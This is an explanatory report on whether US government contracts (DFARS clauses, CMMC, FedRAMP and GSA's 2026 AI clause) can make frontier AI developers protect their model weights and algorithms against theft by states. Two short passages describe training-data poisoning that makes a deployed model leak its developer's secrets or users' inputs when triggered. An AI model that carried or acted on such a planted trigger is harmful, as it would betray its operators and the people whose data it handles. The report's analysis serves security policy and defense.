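# Government contracts as a means of setting security requirements for frontier AI developers

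## How a purchase contract can set security rules for an AI developer

The United States government buys AI models and services from the companies that develop them, and like any large buyer, it can attach conditions to the purchase. Some of these conditions cover security, such as how the seller protects its computers, which employees may handle sensitive data, and what the seller must report after a break-in. Most of these security terms are meant to protect government information while a contractor holds it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI), also hold their own models, which a foreign state might want.

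The US government has often regulated risky private industries. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares the security regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid and health records, several of which bind every firm in the industry. A contract needs no new act of Congress, but it binds only the company that signs it, and only to the terms it states. It is unclear whether purchasing alone can bring a developer to the level of security needed against state attackers. That depends largely on the contract terms and on how developers store their models.

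### What there is to steal or alter

Training an AI model produces its weights, the numerical parameters that encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND, explains why the weights are the obvious target for theft. They are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs. To run the model, he needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the prices of the time. His copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

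Algorithms are also worth stealing because a state that obtains a better method can apply it to every model it trains afterwards, provided that it has the chips, data and engineers to do so. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Methods are harder to guard than weights, because weights fill terabytes on a limited number of servers, while a training trick may fit into a few sentences of conversation. Training code is somewhere between the two in difficulty, since a full pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines but sits in repositories and on laptops that many engineers use.

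The training cluster, the large group of chips used to train a model, matters because the weights are produced there and anyone who controls it can interfere with what the model learns. Staff access matters because an attacker can use it to get around technical defenses. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed on how many employees should have access to the weights. Some said the number must fall to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

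A state might also prefer to alter a model rather than copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which someone poisons the training data so that the deployed model leaks its developer's secrets when triggered. A military customer has a more direct worry, because it would rely on the altered model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about a project to protect AI systems from the most capable states, lists manipulation among the dangers. But the RAND work concentrates on theft, and the 2024 study expressly excluded model integrity. The study's security levels therefore grade a developer's protection against copying, and a high grade is only weak evidence of protection against tampering.

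### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, RAND published a scale from SL1 to SL5 that defines each level by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources behind one operation | Some of RAND's suggested measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Best-effort encryption of weights; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; all encryption keys in a key management system |
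| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant software interfaces to the weights; NIST SP 800-171 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of output; FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a fully isolated network, except in production use; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

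Defense against states begins at SL4. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, while SL5 concerns the few targets that such a state prioritizes most. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker, but says only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to get there.

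Two federal standards appear in the table. NIST SP 800-171 lists security requirements for contractors' own systems that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified government information that law or policy requires holders to protect. The FedRAMP program assesses and authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, and High is its strictest baseline. RAND treats each standard as one of dozens of measures at its security level, so meeting NIST SP 800-171 is not enough on its own to reach SL3.

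The scale is also poorly suited to contracts as it stands. RAND wrote that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." If a contract only specified "SL4," an auditor would have a goal and a list of suggestions, but no agreed test for passing. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

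RAND has extended the scale since 2024 but has not replaced it. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the original definitions and added a parallel set of levels for algorithms, which developers are to apply in addition to suitable protection for the weights. They proposed calling the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for "weight security level," to distinguish the two sets. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the missing standard, at least for the top level, as *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It focuses on requirements that developers must plan for years ahead, such as facility construction and hardware procurement.

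### The purchasing routes

The security terms a developer faces depend first on how the government buys. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) sets the general rules, and defense contracts add a supplement, the DFARS. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, outlines the purchasing routes in *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, a 2026 article in Washington Technology. The article covers a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (DoD), also styled the Department of War since September 2025, over what the military may do with Anthropic's models. It is about rights of use, but whose terms come first matters just as much for security.

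An agency has the most room to set security terms in a negotiated contract under FAR Part 15. Procurement regulations already require the contracting officer to include some security clauses, depending on the kind of work. The central one in defense contracts is DFARS clause 252.204-7012, which requires contractors to safeguard covered defense information. Classified work is also subject to the separate rules of the National Industrial Security Program. These rules protect the government's information, so an agency has to negotiate if it wants a developer to guard the weights in its own research cluster or let inspectors into the cluster. Tillipman notes that agencies often avoid Part 15 for AI because it is slow, and that DoD's leadership has pushed for fast, commercial-first buying.

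Agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software under FAR Part 12. The contract starts from the seller's standard terms, and the regulation limits the government's ability to add requirements that are not customary in the market. The agency therefore gets mostly the same security commitments that the developer makes to its business customers. It can ask for more, but the developer must agree and will often want something in return. Some government clauses still apply to commercial purchases. The DFARS clause traditionally has, except when the purchase consists solely of off-the-shelf items, and a developer that sells DoD the same product it sells everyone else can argue that this exception applies.

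An other transaction agreement is a negotiated agreement outside the FAR that agencies often use for prototypes. DoD signed such agreements in 2025, worth up to $200 million each, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Apart from what statutes require, these agreements contain only the clauses that the parties write into them. An agency could therefore negotiate protection for model weights that no standard clause provides, but if it rushes, it could end up with less protection than a routine FAR contract offers.

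The government often does not deal directly with the developer. An agency may turn on an AI feature in office software it already licenses, in which case the existing terms apply and changing them means reopening the whole deal. It may order from a schedule of pre-negotiated offers run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, and inherit the terms GSA negotiated. Or it may get the model through a reseller, a cloud provider or a prime contractor that has built the model into a larger system. The security clauses then bind the company that signed the contract. They apply to the developer only through a flow-down, a term that the prime contractor must impose on its subcontractors, or through whatever the intermediary and the developer have agreed. Under such a contract, a cloud provider can protect its own copy of a model to a high standard while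 the developer, which holds the original, has no obligation to the government.

### Four conditions for a term to work

A contract term changes how a developer protects its models only if the agreement with the developer includes it, it covers the asset at risk, someone checks compliance, and the penalty for a breach outweighs the cost of complying. Mitch and colleagues studied existing regimes and reached a similar list: security requirements, verification, enforcement, and a body with the authority and expertise to run them. They found more frequent gaps in the security that firms adopted where one of these was weak.

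Take a clause of four words: "store the weights encrypted." It asks for little, since RAND already expects encryption of some kind at SL1.

Suppose an agency drafts a clause requiring the model's weights to be encrypted, then buys the model as an add-on to its office software. The base license doesn't include the clause, so the developer hasn't agreed to it, and the agency would have to renegotiate the license to add it. If the agency buys through a reseller instead, it may get the clause into the contract, but that contract binds the reseller, which doesn't have the weights, and not the developer.

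When a security clause about "the weights" goes into a developer's contract, the lawyers still have to settle which copies it covers. In a contract for a service, the natural reading is the copy that serves the government. Under that reading, the developer can encrypt that copy and leave the research copies as they were. RAND counted five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation at another organization. An attacker will look for the copy that is easiest to steal, and RAND warned that one less secure copy is enough to defeat an otherwise comprehensive defense.

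A better-drafted clause would cover every copy of the weights, wherever the developer keeps it. But if nobody outside the company may inspect its systems, the government has to take the company's word that it has complied. Encryption is easy to do badly. A developer that stores the keys on the same server as the weights meets the clause's wording but barely slows an intruder who gets into that server. An inspector would notice this within a day, but the government would not learn of it from a signed statement of compliance. Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that commercial purchasing makes it hard for the government to obtain audit rights, which means that the most common purchasing route is weak on verification too.

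Finally, suppose an inspector finds unencrypted weights in the research cluster. Whether the encryption clause works depends on what the developer expects to lose by breaking it. Roughly, a company that looks only at money complies when p × L > C, where p is the chance that the government discovers a breach and acts on it, L is the resulting loss, and C is the cost of complying minus whatever the company gains from better security. To use invented numbers, if the company would lose $50 million in profit and puts the chance at one in five, the expected penalty is $10 million. Encrypting stored files should cost far less than that, so the clause works. If the government never terminates a contract over such a finding, p falls to nearly zero and the clause gives the company little financial reason to comply, however good the inspection was.

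A contract penalty is more likely to get a developer to adopt encryption than to adopt more expensive security measures. The measures required at SL4 and SL5 cost much more because they slow research and change how a company builds its data centers. A penalty that is more than large enough to make a developer adopt encryption might not persuade it to isolate its model weights on a separate network. Unlike a regulated nuclear plant, a developer can also avoid the requirements by declining the government's business.

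Mitch and colleagues compared possible regimes for AI security. They rated a program that authorizes developers for federal use "medium" on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance, and they rated standards set by statute "high" on both. The ratings are tentative because these programs do not yet exist. A more informative difference is that requirements in the purchasing model rise with the sensitivity of the government's data and the impact of its use, while only the statutory model explicitly aims to protect against state attackers.

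## The standard defense cybersecurity clauses and their certification

DoD's standard cybersecurity clauses apply only to the contractor systems that handle unclassified government information. An AI developer can therefore comply fully without applying them to the cluster that trains its models.

DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) contains the current wording of the clauses. This order replaces part of the published DFARS while the government rewrites its procurement rules. The central clause, 252.204-7012, kept its number. According to Redstone GCI's *SPRS Self Assessment Requirements Remain for CMMC Despite DFARS Overhaul Changes*, DoD renumbered a related clause on government assessments from 252.204-7020 to 252.240-7997.

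### From government information to a contractor's duties

Suppose DoD hires an AI developer to build a maintenance assistant for a fighter aircraft and sends it engineering drawings marked as CUI. In DFARS terms, the drawings are "covered defense information." Under the class deviation, such information either comes from DoD, which identifies it in the contract, or is collected, developed or stored by the contractor in support of the contract. A contractor can therefore create covered information itself, for example by writing a technical report based on the drawings.

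When the developer loads the drawings onto a server, that server becomes part of a "covered contractor information system." Clause 252.204-7012 then requires the developer to give the system adequate security, which means meeting at least the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. These cover areas such as access control, system monitoring and incident response. DoD still uses Revision 2 of the list, although NIST, the federal standards institute, published Revision 3 in 2024. NIST wrote the list to protect confidentiality, though some of its requirements also make tampering harder.

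The developer must also report a cyber incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it. It must hand over any malicious software it has isolated and, if DoD asks, storage media or access to the affected systems. A subcontractor also reports directly to DoD and gives the report number to the prime contractor. To make companies less afraid of reporting, the class deviation bars contracting officers from treating a report, by itself, as proof of inadequate security.

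The reporting duty has the same limits as the security duty. If intruders copied model weights from a research cluster and never touched a covered system, clause 252.204-7012 would not normally require the developer to report the theft to DoD.

### The three CMMC levels

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds a check before DoD awards a contract. The rule that created the program took effect on December 16, 2024 (Federal Register, 2025), and a second rule, published in September 2025, brought it into contracts. The DoD office that needs the work chooses a CMMC level, and the contracting officer puts it in the solicitation. Before awarding the contract, the officer looks up the bidder in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a DoD database, and cannot award it to a bidder without a current status at the required level.

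| Level | Information it protects | Requirements | Assessor under the program rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15, from FAR clause 52.204-21 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2 | The contractor or a certified private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI at higher risk from advanced attackers | The same 110, plus 24 from NIST SP 800-172 | DoD's own assessment center, every three years |

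Federal contract information includes almost any non-public information that the government provides, or that a contractor generates for it, under a contract. The questions that military staff type into a model and the answers they get back would probably qualify, even if none contained CUI. But Level 1's 15 requirements are basic ones, such as limiting access to authorized users and running protection against malicious code.

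Level 3 is the most relevant to state attackers. Its 24 requirements come from SP 800-172, which NIST wrote as a supplement for CUI that well-resourced, persistent hacking groups are likely to target. DoD's selection includes a 24-hour security operations center and active searches for intruders. Before seeking Level 3, a contractor must pass a Level 2 assessment by a private assessor. Level 3 is theoretical for now, since DoD's CMMC page lists only the self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2.

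### How a Level 2 score works

The program rule, 32 CFR part 170, gives each requirement a weight. A contractor starts with 110 points. It loses 5 for an unmet requirement whose absence could lead to serious exploitation of the network or loss of CUI, 3 where the effect is more confined, and 1 where it is limited or indirect. Failing to restrict a system to authorized users costs 5 points, for example, while failing to limit unsuccessful login attempts costs 1. With a, b and c as the numbers of unmet 5-point, 3-point and 1-point requirements:

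score = 110 − 5a − 3b − c

A contractor that fails three 5-point requirements, four 3-point requirements and six 1-point requirements loses 15 + 12 + 6 = 33 of 110 points and scores 77. Final Level 2 status requires meeting all 110 requirements, and conditional status requires at least 80 percent of the points, or 88, so this contractor gets neither.

Reaching 88 would not be enough either, because the rule generally lets a contractor postpone only 1-point requirements. If this contractor fixed its three 5-point failures, its score would rise to 92, but the four 3-point failures would still keep it from getting the conditional status. If it fixed those too, it would have 104 points and only six 1-point gaps, and it could get that status.

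The rule makes an exception for encryption. A contractor that encrypts CUI with a product that lacks federal validation loses 3 points and may postpone the fix. Failing to encrypt CUI at all loses 5 points and can't be postponed. The rule also names a few small requirements that no contractor may postpone, including escorting visitors, keeping physical access logs and controlling connections to outside systems. The contractor must have a written system security plan from the start.

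DoD can award a contract to a contractor with conditional status, which lasts up to 180 days. The contractor may therefore handle CUI for about six months on a system with as many as 22 known gaps, if each is worth one point. At Level 1, by contrast, a contractor must meet all 15 requirements before the award.

A contractor that assesses itself calculates this score and enters it in DoD's database, and one of its officials affirms each year that the company still complies. False statements can be expensive. In November 2026, two related contractors agreed to pay $13 million over alleged failures that included inaccurate assessments, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026).

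### The suspended phase-in

According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, DoD planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 was to add Level 2 certification by private assessors on November 10, 2026. Level 3 assessments would have followed in 2027, and the program would have covered all applicable contracts in 2028.

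DoD suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, before it began, and said in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defense work. National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains that during the suspension, DoD offices may ask for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2 but may not require a private assessor or a Level 3 assessment. A September 3 memo made the suspension binding on contracting officers, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). They must also remove the suspended requirements from existing contracts. Clause 252.204-7012 still applies in full, and DoD says it will continue to carry out some assessments itself.

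A task force was to review the program within 60 days. In September, DoD's chief information officer said that its request for comments had drawn more than 1,100 responses, DefenseScoop reported. By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The pause was still in place when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on November 18, so CMMC is still in Phase 1 at the start of December 2026. Under the revised DFARS text, CMMC still becomes a general condition for contracts involving federal contract information or CUI on November 10, 2028. That date looks doubtful because the July announcement also suspended future milestones.

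The complaints behind the pause come mostly from small manufacturers. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that one witness at the November hearing said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make the necessary fixes. A frontier developer could easily afford that, although its own systems would cost more to assess. But the pause applies to companies of every size, so DoD currently cannot use CMMC to require an outside assessment of even the largest AI company.

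Some contractors are seeking certification anyway. Most respondents to a survey by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, were still working toward Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin has an interest in that result, and its respondents may be more likely to seek certification than contractors in general.

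### Why a developer's own weights are usually outside the rules

Restarting the outside assessments would do little to protect model weights, because a developer's own weights are normally not controlled unclassified information (CUI). Federal rules limit CUI to information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on its behalf. The definition (32 CFR 2002.4) expressly excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was made for one. That exclusion covers a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers, regardless of the harm a foreign state could do with a stolen copy.

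A CMMC status also applies to a particular information system, not the whole company. The class deviation requires a status for each system that will handle federal contract information or CUI in performing the contract. Contractors often set up a separate environment, known as an enclave, and have only that assessed. The AI developer in the aircraft example could put the drawings on a small group of servers, meet all 110 requirements there and correctly report a perfect Level 2 score. Its training cluster, code repositories and main store of weights would be out of scope as long as they were properly separated from the enclave and handled no CUI.

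Limiting the assessment to an enclave is legitimate. The drawings are probably safer there than on the company's general network, and assessing fewer machines costs less. But it is a mistake to treat "CMMC Level 2" as a measure of how well the company protects its models.

If the developer runs a model inside the enclave to analyze the drawings, the enclave's security protects only the copy of the weights stored there. Many purchases may involve no enclave, because DoD gets the model as a cloud service. Under clause 252.204-7012, cloud services that a contractor operates for the government are subject to a separate DFARS clause and DoD's cloud security rules, while NIST SP 800-171 mainly covers the contractor's internal systems.

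The reforms under discussion would narrow the program further. Witnesses at the November hearing complained that unclear markings lead companies to secure whole packages of data when only a small part needs protection, MeriTalk reports. The witness who described the $200,000 quote said the task force had similarly concluded that clearer marking had the most potential to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. This reform is sensible for a machine shop, but it would tie the rules even more closely to marked government information, and a developer's weights carry no such marking. Congress has taken a different approach for AI, ordering DoD to extend frameworks such as CMMC to purchased AI, including model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026).

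### When weights could become CUI

The case for protecting a model's weights as CUI is clearest when the developer has tuned the model on CUI. Models can memorize and later reproduce parts of their training data. If the aircraft assistant has memorized passages from controlled manuals, anyone who steals its weights may be able to extract those passages, so there is a good argument that the weights contain CUI and need the same protection as the manuals. The developer also produced the weights in support of a DoD contract, which fits the second half of the DFARS definition.

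The rules are less clear when nobody can show that the tuned model reproduces anything controlled. The definitions in the class deviation do not mention model weights, but they cover "controlled technical information," meaning technical information with a military or space application whose distribution is restricted. They count data sets and software code as technical information. Weights tuned for a weapons program might therefore qualify even without memorized text, though a general-purpose model that learned the format of a DoD form probably would not. DoD could avoid the dispute by stating in the contract that the tuned weights are CUI. Otherwise, the developer has to judge for itself and has an incentive to conclude that they are not.

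Weights could also become CUI if DoD paid a developer to train a model from scratch for military use. The developer would then be creating the model for the government, although a law, regulation or policy would still have to call for controls on it. DoD has no need for such a project if it can buy an existing model.

Even if tuned weights are CUI, the original model generally isn't. Developers often tune a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Only the adapter is then trained on the government's data. The developer needs a copy of the original weights in the enclave to run the adapter, but the master copy can stay in the research cluster.

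Where the developer tunes the model matters more than how the tuned model is labeled. If the developer used its main training cluster, that cluster would process CUI and become a covered system, subject to all 110 requirements. DoD's standard clauses do not prevent the developer from renting or building a separate cluster instead, so even a contract that involves a lot of CUI may not bring the main training cluster under the rules.

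### Purchases that may not carry the clauses

The off-the-shelf exception to clause 252.204-7012 also applies to the assessment clause and the CMMC clause. The FAR defines an off-the-shelf item as a commercial product that is sold in substantial quantities on the open market and that the government receives without modification. Standard software that DoD installs on its own machines fits this definition. A subscription to a hosted AI model is harder to classify, because the definition covers "items of supply" and a subscription looks more like a service. The developer would lose the exception if the contract included tuning the model or adapting it to a military network, since the purchase would no longer be solely off-the-shelf.

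Losing the exception only means that the clauses go into the contract. If the developer never handles covered defense information, clause 252.204-7012 doesn't require it to secure any system.

Other transaction agreements contain the standard clauses only if the parties write them in, and some apparently include CMMC requirements. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* reports that DoD's instructions for the suspension cover existing "contracts and agreements" and direct agreements officers, the officials who handle such deals, to remove the suspended assessments. This evidence is indirect and doesn't show how often such agreements include CMMC terms.

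Federal CUI rules put some pressure on DoD to include protections. They direct agencies to make an agreement with a company before sharing CUI with it, where feasible, and to use NIST SP 800-171 when setting requirements for the company's systems. But those rules concern the government's information too. If an agreements officer copied the standard clauses into a deal with a frontier developer, their requirements would still apply only where CUI was involved.

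## FedRAMP authorization and the terms of civilian AI purchases

Civilian agencies do not use DoD's cybersecurity clauses. They mostly buy AI as a hosted service that staff open in a browser, and the main security condition on such a purchase is FedRAMP authorization. In October 2026, GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, added a contract clause specifically for AI. Like the DoD clauses, FedRAMP and the GSA clause center on the government's own data, so they apply to a developer's model only where that data reaches it.

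### How a cloud service gets FedRAMP authorization

The provider first defines the authorization boundary, the set of systems the assessment will cover. It then chooses one of three baselines according to how much harm a breach would do: Low for limited, Moderate for serious, and High for severe or catastrophic. Each baseline is a list of controls from NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalog of security measures for information systems. The Rev5 baselines, which FedRAMP published in 2023, contain 156 controls at Low, 323 at Moderate and 410 at High. DoD adds its own cloud grades, called impact levels, on top of the FedRAMP baselines.

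The provider documents how it meets each control, and an independent assessor tests the controls and reports any weaknesses. FedRAMP reviews this package of documentation and test results and authorizes the service. An agency that wants to use the service must still issue its own authority to operate, an official's formal decision to accept the risk. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of its new rules, the agency must base that decision on the existing package.

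FedRAMP is changing its vocabulary to distinguish these two decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the new rules call FedRAMP's own approval a "certification" and replace Low, Moderate and High with Classes B, C and D. A new Class A is for providers that plan to seek a higher class later. According to FedScoop (2026), providers could adopt the rules from July 4, 2026, and must follow them from January 1, 2027, while the Rev5 path stays open until June 11, 2027. At the start of December 2026, both sets of terms are in use.

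FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require a provider to keep reporting after approval, with a summary every three months of past and planned changes to its certification data. Regular reports matter for a chatbot because the developer may replace the model behind it several times a year.

### The 20x path and the priority track for AI

In 2025, FedRAMP began testing a faster path to authorization called 20x. A Rev5 package consists largely of written descriptions of each control. Under 20x, the provider shows that its service meets a shorter list of security capabilities, called key security indicators, and automates as much of the evidence as it can. For example, a provider might show that it encrypts traffic by running a daily check of its server settings and publishing the result in a form that FedRAMP's software can read.

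FedRAMP described the indicators as a layer that summarizes SP 800-53 controls, so one indicator can stand for several. Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes*, a compliance vendor's guide, put the number of indicators at 51 for Class B and 56 for Class C in May 2026. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* requires clear pass/fail criteria for each one. An automated check can catch a changed setting within a day, while an annual test might miss it for months. But the automated check measures only what the provider set it up to measure inside the boundary.

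The first FedRAMP 20x pilot ran from April to September 2025. It required no agency sponsor and offered a 12-month authorization at the Low impact level. FedRAMP (2025) limited the pilot to services hosted on a cloud it had already authorized, so providers could rely on the host's existing controls for much of the infrastructure. FedRAMP received 26 complete packages and finished reviewing 13, according to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*.

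In August 2025, GSA announced that FedRAMP would review some conversational AI services ahead of others. To qualify, a provider had to be able to meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization*, a vendor's guide, lists six eligibility requirements, including evidence of demand from agencies. Briefly's *GSA to prioritize select AI models for FedRAMP approval*, a news digest, also lists business features such as single sign-on.

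Knox Systems notes that priority on FedRAMP's AI track changes only the order of review. A chatbot on the track therefore has to pass the same tests as any other service seeking the same authorization level. The track's weakness is that it led first to a Low authorization. Low is meant for data whose exposure would do limited harm, but employees can paste almost anything into a chatbot. An agency has to keep more sensitive material out through its own rules and settings, or wait for a service with a higher authorization.

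### Which developers' products have an authorization

FedRAMP authorizes a particular service, not a company or a model. One seller can therefore offer a model through a service authorized at the High level while another offers the same model through a service with no authorization.

Agencies first got access to frontier models at the FedRAMP High level mostly through the large cloud providers. Microsoft obtained High authorization for its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024, which gave agencies access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude became available at the High level through Amazon's government cloud in 2025. Google, which is both a developer and a cloud provider, obtained High authorization that year for Gemini in its Workspace office software. FedRAMP's online marketplace lists the current status of each service, and the list changes often.

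Who holds a FedRAMP authorization matters for the security of a model's weights. Microsoft's authorization covers the systems on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, but not OpenAI's own research servers. A developer that seeks authorization for its own chatbot has to open some of its own systems to an assessor. This makes direct authorization more useful as a security condition, though how much more depends on which systems the developer includes in the authorization boundary.

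### Drawing the boundary around a chatbot

Suppose an agency subscribes to a chatbot that the developer hosts itself. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) sets the test for what the assessment must cover. A system is in scope if it is likely to handle federal customer data or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. The rule does not mention AI, but applied to a chatbot it gives roughly these results:

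| Part of the developer's systems | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web interface and programming interface | Yes | Employees' questions pass through them |
| Inference servers, which run the model | Yes | They process the questions and produce the answers |
| Stored conversations and logs | Yes, if they contain agency data or could expose it | A thief could read them directly |
| Deployed copy of the weights | Usually | Altered weights could corrupt answers or leak data |
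| Release system that installs new weights | Probably | An attacker who controls it can replace the deployed model |
| Training cluster and research code | Usually not | They do not normally handle the agency's data |
| Other copies of the weights | Usually not | Stealing them leaves the agency's data untouched |

The training cluster is the most debatable entry. An attacker who poisons the training data could make the finished model leak what users type into it, so the cluster is arguably likely to affect confidentiality. But the provider determines the scope, and FedRAMP wrote the rule to keep boundaries narrow. In an earlier draft of the standard, FedRAMP told providers to exclude anything that neither handles federal information nor is likely to affect it. A developer could reasonably start its boundary where finished weights arrive for release and test them there.

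The case for including the research copies is even weaker. If a foreign state copies the weights from a research server, the theft does not expose the agency's conversations or disrupt its chatbot. FedRAMP's test covers only danger to federal data, so it gives no reason to include that server, however valuable its contents. The developer may describe such systems in a supplement to its package, but FedRAMP will not certify them.

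Even inside the authorization boundary, FedRAMP controls protect model weights only incidentally, because the assessor judges whether they suit the agency's data. Strict access rules and encryption on an inference server do make the model harder to steal, and RAND lists FedRAMP High among its SL4 measures. But a developer serving low-sensitivity data needs only the Low baseline, even if its model would be a prime target for espionage.

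FedRAMP does not cover software that a provider delivers for an agency to install and run on its own systems, because the rules do not count it as a cloud service. An agency that downloads a model and runs it locally therefore has to secure it under its own procedures.

### GSA's contract clause for AI

Any further protection has to come from the contract. GSA published the first draft of its AI clause, 552.239-7001 in its supplement to the FAR, on March 6, 2026. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. GSA revised the clause in June and issued the final version on September 28.

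The clause took effect on October 19 as a class deviation. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it applies to new GSA solicitations from that date, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add it to its Schedule contracts on November 6. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

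The clause changed considerably between March and September, as the text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, shows when set beside the comparison in Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026):

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Those for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model will process government data | Those in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
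| Companies covered besides the contractor | Any that provide, operate or license the AI system | Those in four defined roles, including the model's developer | Subcontractors that handle government data |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Any confirmed or suspected incident | Any affecting a company that handles government data | Those affecting a model used under the contract that may affect government data |
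| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | General ban dropped, limits on foreign government control kept | Contractor must maximize use of systems developed and run in the United States |

The final clause requires the contractor to keep government data on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services, unless the contracting officer consents in writing to another arrangement. Because the data may be kept on agreed premises, FedRAMP is not strictly mandatory. The contractor must also keep the data separate from that of other customers and may not train models on it without authorization. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that the contractor must encrypt the data in transit and keep audit logs.

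GSA's clause is clearer than DoD's about models tuned for the government. The March draft required the contractor to treat a customized model as the government's confidential information. The final clause reserves custom developments, including any fine-tuned weights, for government use and requires the contractor to delete them when the contract ends, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). These requirements apply whether or not the weights count as CUI. But the developer keeps the base model, and the clause does not specify how to protect other copies of it.

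The clause also partly covers tampering. A contractor must give 30 days' notice before a material change, such as replacing the model, and must disclose whether it has modified the model at a foreign government's request. These notices would help an agency avoid a supplier under foreign influence, but they would not reveal a change that an intruder made without the contractor's knowledge.

### What industry objected to

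Contractors' objections mostly concerned cost, ownership and scope. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed several of the June revisions but called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. A reseller of such a model may have no contract with the developer and no way to impose terms on that developer. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) similarly noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft would apply to developers who were not party to the main contract.

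Nvidia proposed narrowing the clause. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. GSA largely adopted this approach in the final flow-down terms, so the clause now imposes duties on companies that handle government data but generally not on those that only trained the model.

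The principle is sensible if the aim is to protect agency records, since a company that never sees them cannot leak them. But it gives up the clause's most direct way to set requirements for a developer's own security. If an integrator runs the model on its own cloud, the developer never handles government data, so it could lose the original weights to a foreign state without breaching any duty under the clause.

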